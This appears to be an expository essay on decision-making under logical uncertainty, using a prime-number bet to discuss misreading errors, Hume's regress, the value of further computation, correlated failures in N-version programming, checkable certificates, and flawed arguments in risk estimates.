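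Cozic gives the example of an uninsured agent that would have $10,000 normally but only $2,000 after a disaster. Insurance would change these amounts to $9,000 and $7,000. An agent that chooses the action with the best worst case should buy the insurance. But if it cannot follow the policy's formula and thinks the insurance might leave it with only $1,500 after a disaster, the same rule leads it to decline.

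Cozic argues that awareness structures cannot model the choices of agents with logical limits well. Decision rules work with the states that an agent considers possible, but awareness structures represent the agent's logical limits in a separate list of claims. The modeller must either ignore that list or invent a new decision rule. With impossible states, the agent's limits affect its choices through the usual decision rules.

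Cozic acknowledges that this is a framework for modellers and not a theory of what people actually believe. The agent in his model also applies its decision rule perfectly, however complicated its states are. Assigning utility remains a harder problem when the prize is impossible. For example, a mathematician who hopes to prove a false conjecture would have to put a value on having a proof that cannot exist.

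### Prices that become coherent in the limit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every claim in a formal mathematical language and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. The paper treats probabilities as prices, as de Finetti did. Its criterion is roughly that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits from the prices over time. This allows a trader who knows that 91 is composite to make a limited profit from one bad price.

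The probability the algorithm assigns to each claim converges to a limit, which is 1 if the claim is provable and 0 if its negation is. Together, these limits form a coherent probability distribution. The algorithm also learns patterns, often long before it could check the individual claims. If a simple rule generates an endless series of provable claims, the algorithm learns to give the later ones high probabilities even when their proofs are too long to find in time.

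The criterion does not determine the price of a particular claim on a particular day. The algorithm could price "91 is prime" at 0.88 for the first thousand days, or at 0.01, and meet the criterion either way if its later prices were good enough. Traders can make only a limited profit in a thousand days, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profit. A player who must answer today therefore has to base its probability on something else, such as how common primes are and how often its test fails.

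## What if the agent misreads the output or doubts its own checks?

The posteriors calculated so far assume that the agent knows what its procedure returned, but it may have misread the output. The possibility of such mistakes limits how sure the agent can be of an answer, however accurate the procedure is. The agent may also be wrong about how often it makes them. David Hume argued that doubts of this kind, followed far enough, would leave nobody believing anything.

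### The truth, the output and the reading

A model of misreading has to separate the truth (whether the number is prime), the output (what the procedure returned) and the reading (what the agent takes it to have returned). If the output differs from the truth with probability e, and the reading differs from the output with probability m, the reading is wrong with probability

e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)

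The first term covers a wrong output that the agent reads correctly, and the second covers a correct output that it misreads. If both errors happen, they cancel and the agent gets the right answer. If the procedure is wrong 1 time in 100 and the agent misreads 1 time in 1,000, the agent gets the wrong answer about 1.1% of the time.

The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the procedure is wrong as often on primes as on composites, and that the agent misreads "prime" as often as "not prime". It also assumes independence, meaning that the agent is as likely to misread a wrong output as a right one. Independence matters little when the error rates are small, because the total error rate always lies between the difference and the sum of the two rates, here 0.9% and 1.1%.

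Rabin's randomised test always passes a prime but can also pass a composite, so an agent that uses it needs a separate probability for each case. If the agent misreads the output with probability m, it reads "Yes" for a prime with probability 1 − m. For a composite that passes the test with probability f, it reads "Yes" with probability f(1 − m) + m(1 − f).

### When a misreading calls for an impossible state

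Misreading a screen is a physical event, like a chip overheating. If the agent does not know what the output had to be, it can represent its doubt about the output using only states in which mathematics holds. Suppose it runs Rabin's test on 91 without seeing the random pick. Some picks lead to a "Yes" and others to a "No", so either output is possible, and the agent could misread either one. It needs an impossible state only to represent its doubt about whether 91 is prime.

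For an agent that knows both the program and the input, only one output is mathematically possible. The rule of thumb that checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 must return "prime" on 91. There are eight combinations of whether 91 is prime, what the program returns and what the agent reads, but only two are possible. In both, 91 is composite and the program returns "prime", which the agent either reads correctly or misreads as "not prime".

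Suppose the program's correct output is "prime". If this agent reads "prime" and wonders whether the program returned "not prime", it is considering an impossible state, even though people often misread screens. If it reads "not prime", it has misread the screen, and the state in which it read correctly is impossible. This assumes that the machine runs the program as written. A hardware fault that changes the output is an ordinary possible event.

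Halpern and colleagues use an output function that has one value for each machine, input and state. To distinguish the output from the agent's reading of it, a modeller therefore has to include that reading in the description of each state.

### How misreading limits the posterior

Suppose the player of the $2 bet runs Rabin's test several times on a random odd number below 2⁴⁰. The program shows a single verdict, which is "prime" if every run returned "Yes" and "not prime" otherwise. As before, the prior for "prime" is 0.07 and composites pass half of all runs, but the player now misreads one verdict in 1,000. The table shows how likely the number is to be prime once the player has read "prime".

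| Runs behind the verdict | Posterior without misreading | Posterior with m = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 0.974 |
| 14 | 0.9992 | 0.986 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.987 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.987 |

Running the test more times makes a composite less likely to pass, but it doesn't make the player less likely to misread "not prime" as "prime". Of 100,000 numbers, about 7,000 are prime and 93,000 are composite. Even with a perfect test, a player who misreads one result in 1,000 will read "prime" for 6,993 of the primes and 93 of the composites, so 98.7% of the numbers it reads as prime are prime.

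The $2 bet requires a probability of about 0.999, so the player should decline. Answering "prime" would lose $11.15 on average. In the $1,000 bet, the same reading is more than enough, and answering earns about $974 on average.

To answer "prime" in the $2 bet, the player needs odds of at least 1,001 to 1. With a perfect test, this means

(1 − m)/m × 0.07/0.93 ≥ 1,001

so m must be below about 0.000075, or one verdict in 13,300. What counts is almost entirely how often the player takes "not prime" for "prime". If it also made the opposite mistake with one prime in ten, the limit would fall only to 0.000068. A program that prints "composite" instead of "not prime" may therefore be safer, since nobody can turn "composite" into "prime" by overlooking a "not".

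The player can still safely act on the verdict "not prime". Only about 7 of the 92,914 numbers that the player reads as "not prime" are prime, and giving that answer earns $1.92 on average.

Misreading matters more as numbers get longer. Among odd numbers of a thousand decimal digits, only about one in 1,150 is prime, so a player who misreads one verdict in 1,000 will read "prime" for more composites than primes. Even in the $1,000 bet, it should then answer "not prime" after reading "prime". For the $2 bet, it could misread at most about one verdict in 1.15 million. Seven more runs of the test make up for the rarity of such primes, but the player's reading would have to become almost 90 times as reliable.

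### Reading each run separately

This limit applies to a single reading. Suppose the program instead shows the result of every run, and the player reads them one at a time, with an independent 0.001 chance of misreading each. For a prime, the player reads "Yes" 99.9% of the time. For a composite that passes half of all runs, the player reads "Yes" half the time, because misreading "Yes" as "No" is as common as the reverse.

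Each "Yes" then multiplies the odds for "prime" by 1.998, instead of the 2 that perfect reading would give. After 14 of them, the posterior is 0.9992, and the player should still answer "prime". If the player read only a single overall verdict, one misreading would be enough to make a composite look prime. With separate readings, a composite must be read as "Yes" 14 times in a row.

A "No" no longer proves that the number is composite, since the player may have misread it. The player reads "No" in one in 1,000 runs on a prime and in half of runs on a composite, so a "No" divides the odds for "prime" by 500, which cancels about nine "Yes" readings. After one "No", the player would need a total of 23 "Yes" readings to answer "prime" in the $2 bet.

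Reading a single verdict twice would also get past the limit if the two readings were independent. With a perfect test, two such readings of "prime" would make the odds about 75,000 to 1. But the readings may not be independent, because a smudge on the screen could cause the same mistake in both.

### Hume's regress

All these figures depend on m, which the agent has to estimate from its record of past mistakes and can get wrong. Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that such doubts have no natural end.

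1. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes when they apply them. Anyone who reaches a result should therefore consider how often their reasoning has been right before, and this turns knowledge into probability.
2. The judgement about one's own reasoning is also only probable, so it needs a check of its own.
3. That check can be wrong too, as can the check on it, and so on for ever.
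4. Each check weakens the original belief, even when it comes out in the belief's favour, because the check is itself only probable.
5. Nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions, so reason left to itself would destroy every belief.

Hume supports the first step with the example of long sums, which merchants do not trust without safeguards in their accounts. A long sum is a series of additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be too, so he concludes that even the simplest addition is only probable. The doubt about each addition can be tiny. If someone does 1,000 additions and gets each right with an independent probability of 0.9999, the chance that all are right is only about 0.90.

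Hume did not expect anyone to give up their beliefs, because he thought people can no more stop judging than stop breathing. After the first check or two, he argued, the reflection becomes so strained that further doubts barely affect what people believe. He took this as evidence that belief has more to do with feeling than with reasoning.

### Does every check weaken a belief?

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth step. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, tests it on someone who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the solution is wrong. They have solved 95% of such equations correctly, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to them. If they check their records and find that the true figure is 97%, they should become more confident in the solution, and the insurance is worth only $30. Thomas Reid had objected in 1785 that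 a favourable check ought to strengthen a belief, and the example supports his objection.

Some of Hume's defenders reply that he was not using "probability" in its modern sense. LoLordo (2000), in *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, takes him to mean the force with which someone holds an idea. A person who sees dark clouds expects rain at once. If they first consider how reliable such expectations have been, and then how well they can judge that, the chain of ideas between clouds and rain gets longer and the expectation gets fainter, even if every new thought is reassuring.

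That may well be what Hume meant, but as a claim about psychology, it gives the bettor no reason to use a lower probability. It also fits poorly with his remark that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof. LoLordo acknowledges that it leaves open how much force the argument has as a standard for reasoning.

In the bet, a doubt about the misreading rate matters if it changes the player's average estimate of that rate. Suppose the player reads a single verdict from a perfect test and believes the misreading rate m is 0.00005, so it should answer "prime" in the $2 bet. If it then decides there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 0.001, its average estimate rises to 0.000145 and it should decline. Hume was therefore right that doubting an estimate can make a difference. But if the player then doubts the 10% and decides that 5% and 15% are equally likely, the average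 stays at 0.000145 and it should still decline.

### Endless chains of probabilities

Many readers have thought that Hume was multiplying probabilities. If an agent gives its answer a probability of 0.9, gives that judgement a probability of 0.9, and continues in this way, the product is 0.35 after ten levels and approaches 0. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that an endless product need not approach 0. For example, 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on never falls below 0.89. But this requires the doubts to shrink quickly, and Hume gives no sign of having this case in mind.

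Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, a title that quotes the philosopher David Stove's verdict on Hume's argument, identify a more basic mistake. They imagine someone who has added the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and got 500,500. Let A be the claim that this total is correct, B the claim that A is probably true, C the claim that B is probably true, and so on. Multiplying counts only the cases where B is true. But A can be true when B is false, for instance because two slips in the addition happened to cancel. The correct formula adds those cases:

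Pr(A) = Pr(A | B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A | not B) × Pr(not B)

In their example, A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, and the same two probabilities apply to B given C and to every later pair. Someone who is certain of B gives A a probability of 0.9. If they doubt B but are certain of C, B has a probability of 0.9, and A has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.86. The table continues the calculation and compares it with simple multiplication.

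| Levels | Multiplying | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.833 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5/6 |

The limit is the probability p that another level of doubt would leave unchanged. Solving p = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) gives p = 5/6. The second level lowers the probability by 0.04, the third by 0.016 and the fourth by 0.0064. Each new doubt has only 0.4 times the effect of the one before, so further doubts never lower the probability below 5/6.

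Doubts can even raise a probability. If we replace 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.8 and 0.3, and give the last claim in the chain a probability of 0.5, the probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.575 and on towards 0.6 as the chain gets longer. Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove in *Fading Foundations* (2017) that such chains usually converge to a value above 0.

A limit above 0 can still mean that the verdict carries no information. Suppose people pass a verdict of "prime" or "not prime" down a line, and each of them reverses it by mistake with probability 0.001. The formula for a misread output applies at every step. After 1,000 steps, the verdict matches the original only 57% of the time, and with more steps the figure approaches 50%. An agent at the end of a very long line learns almost nothing from the verdict and stays close to its prior of 0.07.

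This may be closer to what Hume meant. Millican argues that 0 on Hume's scale means no view either way, which is 0.5 on the modern scale. Hume also compares his regress to a chain of historical testimony, where each witness repeats what the last one said, but he never shows that checking one's own reasoning works like this. Someone who redoes a calculation goes back to the original problem and gains separate evidence, much as the player does by reading each run of the test.

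### Does reason require endless checking?

The philosopher William Morris defends Hume by arguing that it would be arbitrary to stop checking. If a careful reasoner has to assess its first judgement because that judgement might be wrong, it seems to have the same reason to assess the assessment. Millican answers that a further check is worth making only if there is information to base it on. The person with the quadratic equation can look up how often they have been right. They might also have a record of their past estimates of their own reliability, and find that these were always three percentage points too high. They should then lower 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance. But hardly anyone has a record of how well they correct such estimates, so they have no information for another check.

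Millican makes the same point about a computer program that solves equations and then checks its solutions by another method. To assess how accurate those checks are, the program needs an outside source of correct answers. Otherwise it can only repeat the methods it has already used.

Millican also argues that Hume breaks his own rule of judging a method by its record. By that rule, someone who has been right 95% of the time should not end up with no opinion because of a line of reasoning with no record of success. Hume left his own argument out of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), and Millican suspects that working with examples had shown Hume the flaw.

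The player of the bet has another reason to stop, because further doubts may be unable to change its choice. Suppose its doubts have the structure of Peijnenburg and Atkinson's example, with A as the claim that its answer is right. Whatever probability it gives B, the probability of A cannot be above 0.9, so it should decline the $2 bet without going further. For the $1,000 bet it needs to go one level higher. Whatever probability it gives C, the probability of A is then between 0.7 and 0.86, so it should answer. Doubts about the figures of 0.9 and 0.5 themselves would change its choice on the $1,000 bet only if they brought the 0.7 down to about 0.5.

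## When is it worth computing longer or checking again?

An agent that has an answer can often improve it before acting, for example by running a test again or finishing a longer calculation. The value of computation is the expected gain from doing so, compared with acting now. If U₀ is the expected utility of the best action available now, and U(r) is the expected utility of the best action after a result r, then

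Net value = Σᵣ Pr(r) × U(r) − U₀ − cost

The sum covers every result the computation might produce, and the cost includes any harm from the delay. Computing longer is worthwhile when its net value is positive.

### The value of another run

In the $2 bet on a random odd number below 2⁴⁰, suppose the player starts with a 0.07 probability that the number is prime and has a test that passes every prime and half of all composites. Without the test, the player declines and earns $1. A first run returns "No" with probability 0.465, and the player can then answer "not prime" and earn $2. After a "Yes", the player still declines. The run therefore raises the expected payoff to 0.465 × 2 + 0.535 × 1, or about $1.47, so it is worth about 47 cents.

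Suppose each run costs 10 cents. Each "Yes" makes the number less likely to be composite, and so less likely to fail the next run, which makes that run less valuable. After five "Yes" answers, another run is worth about 15 cents, but after six it is worth 9. The player should then decline, because getting the 14 or more "Yes" answers it needs to say "prime" would cost slightly more than it would gain.

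In the $1,000 bet, the player can earn an average of $860 by answering "not prime" without running a test. The table shows how much this average rises if the player commits in advance to a given number of test runs, before subtracting the cost of the runs.

| Planned runs | Expected payoff | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | $860 | $0 |
| 4 | $884 | $24 |
| 6 | $971 | $111 |
| 10 | $998 | $138 |
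| 18 | $999.99 | $140 |

A computation has value only if some result would change the agent's choice. The first run alone is worth nothing, because the player would answer "not prime" whatever the result. Four runs can change the choice, since four "Yes" answers make "prime" the better answer. At 10 cents a run, the best plan is to stop at the first "No" or after 18 "Yes" answers, which costs about 31 cents on average.

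A player that looked only one run ahead would never start. Horvitz and Klein warn about this problem, so their formula can include any number of future steps. They note that researchers still usually look only one step ahead to keep the calculation manageable.

### Searching for a counterexample

Horvitz and Klein apply the value of computation to a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from premises. The program searches for a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

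1. It writes the premises and the denial of the conclusion as a list of clauses. Each clause offers several options, such as "A or not B or C".
2. It picks one option from each clause. A complete set of picks is a path.
3. If the picks so far include both a claim and its negation, it drops every path that begins with them.
4. If it completes a path without a contradiction, it has found a counterexample. If it drops every path, the conclusion follows.

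Their random problems had 20 clauses with three options each, or about 3.5 billion paths. A contradiction at the third clause removes 3¹⁷ (about 129 million) of these at once, so the program can track how much of the search it has covered. Some other methods, which derive consequences until they reach a contradiction, give no indication of how close they are to finishing.

A true claim has no counterexample, so it always survives the search. If p is the prior probability that the claim is true, and f is the chance that a false claim survives this much of the search, Bayes' rule gives

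Pr(true | no counterexample yet) = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

As the search continues, f falls from 1 to 0 and the probability rises from p to 1. In the experiments, the probability rose from 0.3 to 0.68 after 40% of the search, or to 0.84 if the program had first sorted its material.

These figures also show how much a search is worth. Suppose an agent wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether the claim is true and loses $1,000 for a wrong answer. Answering "false" without searching earns $400 on average.

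| | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of searching 40% and then answering | $720 | $888 |
| Expected payoff of answering "true" after 40% with no counterexample | $364 | $685 |
| Value of finishing the search from that point | $636 | $315 |

Completing the search is worth $600 before it starts. Without sorting, if the first 40% of the search produces no counterexample, completing the rest is worth slightly more than $600, because the agent is a little closer to being undecided. It began 70% sure that the claim was false and is now only 68% sure that it is true.

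Horvitz and Klein's stopping rule is to act once further search has no positive net value. Suppose an agent must either finish the search, at a delay cost of $400, or answer now. The agent should finish if the program did not sort its material, but answer "true" now if the program did. An earlier system, Protos, applied the same rule to emergency medicine. It calculated increasingly narrow bounds on a probability that mattered for treatment, and stopped when the expected improvement no longer justified the delay.

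The method needs past data on how long false claims survive, and the experiments supplied this for small problems of one type. In richer logical languages, the number of paths can keep growing during the search, so it is hard to tell what share the program has covered.

### How sensible stopping can look like bias

If an agent stops reading evidence when more is not worth the effort, its conclusion can depend on the order of the evidence. Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give early evidence too much weight. In their example, an agent has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. It can read a series of clues, each more likely right than wrong, but loses a little utility for each one it reads. After enough clues, the next is not worth reading, so the agent ignores the rest.

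Two people who follow the same stopping rule can end up further apart than they started. Suppose both are judging whether a defendant is guilty, and each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by 3. Both stop reading when the odds reach 20 to 1 either way. One starts at 3 to 1 for guilt and the other at 3 to 1 against. The first two pieces of evidence point to guilt, and the next four to innocence. The first person stops after two pieces, at 27 to 1 for guilt, while the second reads all six and stops at 27 to 1 for innocence.

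The first reader reaches odds of 27 to 1 for guilt after two pieces of evidence and stops. The second reads all six and ends at 27 to 1 against. Neither misjudged any evidence, but the first reader never saw the four pieces that pointed to innocence.

### Paying for a faster method

An agent can also pay for information that makes a computation easier. Halpern and Pass call the resulting gain the value of computational information. In their example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is one in 2²⁰, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents.

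Suppose someone offers to tell the agent the first 20 digits. That would leave only 2²⁰ combinations, and the agent has time to try them all, so the attempt would be worth the full $1,000,000. Yet the digits give no information about the secret number, so they seem worthless in the usual sense. Most of the gain comes from the last few digits, since learning ten raises the value only to about $977, and learning 19 raises it to $500,000.

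The agent's states in their model include how the machines behave, so learning that a machine is fast or accurate counts as information like any other. In their version of the prime-number problem, a right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. If primes and composites are equally likely and the agent has no good test, learning of a test that is always right and finishes on time is worth close to 9. If the number is chosen at random, the same information is worth much less, because always answering "not prime" already earns nearly 10.

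Information may also take too much computation to use. Halpern and Pass imagine an informant who will reveal a secret only after the agent factorises the product of two large primes. An agent with unlimited computing power would value the conversation highly, but it may be worth nothing to a real agent.

### When a second check helps

A second check can help only if it might change the agent's choice and can be right when the first check is wrong. Repeated runs of Rabin's randomised primality test meet the second condition, but repeating a fixed rule does not, even in a different program. For example, two programs that divide only by 2, 3 and 5 will both wrongly report 91 as prime.

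Many cases lie between these two. Suppose two programs are each wrong on 1 number in 100 and return the same answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1 number in 10,000. The shared answer is right with probability 0.9999, so the player of the $2 bet should give that answer, earning $1.90 on average.

Suppose that the second program is also wrong on half of the numbers that the first gets wrong. The shared answer is then right with probability only 0.995, and giving it would lose about $3 on average. For the $2 bet, the second program must be right on at least 90% of the first program's mistakes. We cannot tell from its overall accuracy of 99% whether it meets this condition.

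### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, engineers run several separately written programs on the same input, and the system accepts the majority answer. The method's predicted reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

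Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew they must not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of another program, which had already passed several million tests.

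The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs did much worse than the average suggests. One program from the first university failed on 323 inputs, and one from the second university failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

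About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

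The experiment counted joint failures even when the programs gave different wrong outputs, so comparing outputs could still have exposed some of them. It also covered a single task, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude that using several versions may still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

It is also hard to show that a particular set of programs is independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high levels of reliability that life-critical software needs. Language models, AI systems that can write code, have made the question practical again by making extra versions much cheaper, though the lower cost does not make the versions' errors independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability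 via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program.

### Checking an answer instead of solving the problem again

Sometimes an agent can check an answer without solving the problem a second time. Suppose a program classifies 42,799 as composite and outputs the factors 127 and 337. Finding these factors by trying the primes in order takes 31 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. For a number just below 2⁴⁰, the search could take about 82,000 divisions, and the check would still take one multiplication.

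The factors are a certificate, which is extra output that makes an answer easy to verify. Once the agent has checked the multiplication, it no longer matters how reliable the program is, or even whether the factors came from a guess or an opponent. Only a mistake in the check could still mislead the agent.

Prime numbers also have certificates, though these are less obvious. For 97, the certificate is the number 5 and the prime factors of 96, which are 2 and 3. The agent checks that 5⁹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, while 5⁴⁸ and 5³² do not. The powers of 5 therefore leave every remainder from 1 to 96, which is possible only if 97 is prime. For larger numbers, the factors may need certificates of their own.

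Computer scientists have extended this idea to answers without an obvious certificate. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studies checkers that test a program's output on a single input. The usual alternatives are proving that the program is right on every input, which is hard, and ordinary testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee about the next output (grant summary, Grantome).

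A standard example uses two networks of dots and lines, G and H, which count as the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. If a program outputs "same", it can also output the relabelling as a certificate. If it outputs "different", a checker can query the program as follows.

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen network and asks the program whether the result is the same as G.
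3. It accepts the answer if the program says "same" for a shuffled G and "different" for a shuffled H.
4. It repeats the process with new coin tosses.

If G and H are different, a correct program will pass every round. If they are the same, the shuffled network gives no clue about which one the checker chose, so the program can do no better than guess, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Unlike a second program, this checker cannot share the first program's mistake about the problem, because its guarantee depends only on its own coin tosses.

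### Deciding how long to think

Working out whether a computation is worthwhile also takes computation. A player of the prime-number bet may have to choose between several primality tests. It could study a book about them to choose well, but it would first have to decide whether the book is worth reading. Like Hume's regress of doubts, this sequence of decisions has no obvious end. It also seems inconsistent for a theory to assume that an agent chooses its actions imperfectly because thinking takes time and other resources, but that it chooses its method of thinking perfectly.

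Lipman answers by putting all the levels into one model. He starts with the agent's possible actions and adds every procedure for choosing among them. The agent may be unsure about these procedures too, so Lipman adds the procedures for choosing among procedures, and so on. He then asks whether the process reaches a set that contains every way the agent could resolve its doubts about the options in that set.

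The finite levels do not generally include every procedure. A procedure might investigate a question from the first level, then one from the second, and so on for as long as it runs, in which case it belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels, using the infinite ordinals of set theory. He proves that the construction eventually stops adding options if a single computation cannot resolve too many separate doubts.

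The agent does not have to think through this sequence, which is the modeller's way of finding the right set of options. Lipman argues that once the set is complete, we can assume the agent chooses the option that seems best to it, because any further thinking it might do is already one of the options.

This removes the inconsistency, but it gives an agent no rule for when to stop. The proof shows that a complete set exists but not how to construct it. Lipman also takes the agent's view of its options as given, and that view can be badly mistaken. Even in the complete model, no procedure can resolve all uncertainty about itself.

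Horvitz and Klein's approach is more practical. They say that reasoning about how long to compute must either be quick or rely on work done in advance. In the $1,000 bet, for instance, the player can work out once that it should stop at the first "No" or after 18 "Yes" answers, then apply this rule to any number of bets.

### Can calculating be the best option?

Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, gives an argument that calculating is never worthwhile if the calculation itself reduces utility. An agent at a fork in the road can go left, go right, or calculate which is better and then go that way. Calculating leads to one of the same two actions, but with some utility lost. Suppose going left has an expected utility of 10 and going right 6, and calculating reduces utility by 1. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the calculation will favour left,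 calculating has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 8.6, which is less than the 10 from simply going left.

A premise of the argument is that the result of the calculation gives no information about the world. This seems reasonable, since the agent's own probabilities and utilities already determine the result. The value of calculating is then an average of the values of the two actions, minus the value lost by calculating. This is always less than the value of taking the better action without calculating.

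Schwarz considers the reply that calculating is a way of choosing an action, so we should compare it only with other ways of choosing, such as following instinct. He doubts this because it seems possible to choose an action, such as going left, without first choosing how to decide. If every choice required first choosing a method, then choosing the method would require choosing another method, and so on.

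The other reply is that a logically omniscient agent gains nothing from calculating because it already knows the result. An agent that could benefit from calculating has probabilities that are incoherent by the standard rules, and Schwarz asks whether such an agent should still aim to maximise expected utility.

Allowing impossible states solves part of the puzzle. In the prime-number bet, the player's probabilities then link the test's result to whether the number is prime, since the test returns "No" only in states where the number is composite. The assumption that the result gives no information is therefore false, and running the test can be worth up to $140. Similarly, an agent unsure of its arithmetic could treat the result of a calculation as evidence about which road is better. This doesn't settle Schwarz's question about the right aim, because the value of computation is itself an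 expected utility.

### Procedures that may say "I don't know"

For some problems, no procedure can always give an answer and always be right, however long it computes. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves this for simple arithmetic problems whose numbers can be described in many ways.

In the main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver the drug at rates that may differ. The task is to choose how long to give each treatment so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should receive only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any division of the two seconds between the treatments is right.

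The difficulty arises when a rate is described by a computer program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. Two rates that agree to a thousand decimal places may be equal or may differ at a later place. A procedure that must always answer has to settle on an answer at some point. Someone who has its code can write two programs whose rates look equal until the procedure has answered, then differ in the way that makes its answer wrong.

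Bastounis and colleagues prove several results about such problems:

- If each problem has only one fixed description, some procedure answers all of them correctly.
- A procedure that accepts every description and always answers is wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.
- Detecting its errors is harder than solving the problems. Even a randomised checker cannot be right with a probability above 1/2 on every input.
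- A procedure with a time limit can always be right if it may say "I don't know". It gives a proof with each answer, and with enough time it solves every problem that has only one solution.

No program can identify in advance all the problems that have only one solution, so the procedure has to try for a limited time and then give up. The paper concludes that an AI system that handles equivalent questions consistently can be trustworthy only if it can say "I don't know". It defines "trustworthy" as never wrong, which is a very strict standard.

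Testing whether a number is prime is easier, because a slow procedure can always find the right answer. For numbers below 2⁴⁰, dividing by about 82,000 primes is enough. A player with less time can still copy the cautious procedure by dividing for as long as it can and declining if it has not finished. If it divides correctly, it will never give a wrong answer.

But a procedure that is never wrong is not always the best choice for someone placing a bet. The theorem about randomised checkers rules out a guarantee that holds for every input, but an agent can still be 99% sure of its answer to a familiar kind of problem. In the $1,000 bet, such an agent should give its answer.

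## What if the chance of a mistake exceeds the probability that was calculated?

If composite numbers pass a primality test half the time, the chance that one passes 40 independent runs is less than one in a trillion. This figure assumes that the computer works and that the program has no bugs. Each assumption has more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being false, so the player of the prime-number bet should be less confident than the calculation suggests.

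Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about disasters. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The report estimates Pr(X | A), but a decision depends on Pr(X), which also covers the case where the argument is flawed:

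Pr(X) = Pr(X | A) × Pr(A) + Pr(X | not A) × Pr(not A)

In one example, an argument that looks solid has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000.

| The argument is | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.999 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

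The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be about a 99.9% chance that the argument was flawed.

The correction matters most when the calculated probability is extreme. If the calculated probability had been 10%, the same doubts would lower it only to 9.99%. But if the report had ruled out a catastrophe entirely, so that Pr(X | A) was 0, the total would still be one in a million.

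### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory behind it may be inadequate (T stands for an adequate theory), the model may not fit the problem (M for an adequate model), or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation (C for a correct one). The probability that the argument is sound is then

Pr(A) = Pr(T) × Pr(M | T) × Pr(C)

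An astronomer estimating the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model specifies which planets to include and the position, speed and mass of each body, and the calculation gives their paths. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics can be adequate here even though it fails for electrons in atoms. Pr(C) needs no condition because a slip in arithmetic is just as likely whether or not the model is good.

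History has examples of all three kinds of error:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within (theory).
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7 (model).
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones (calculation).

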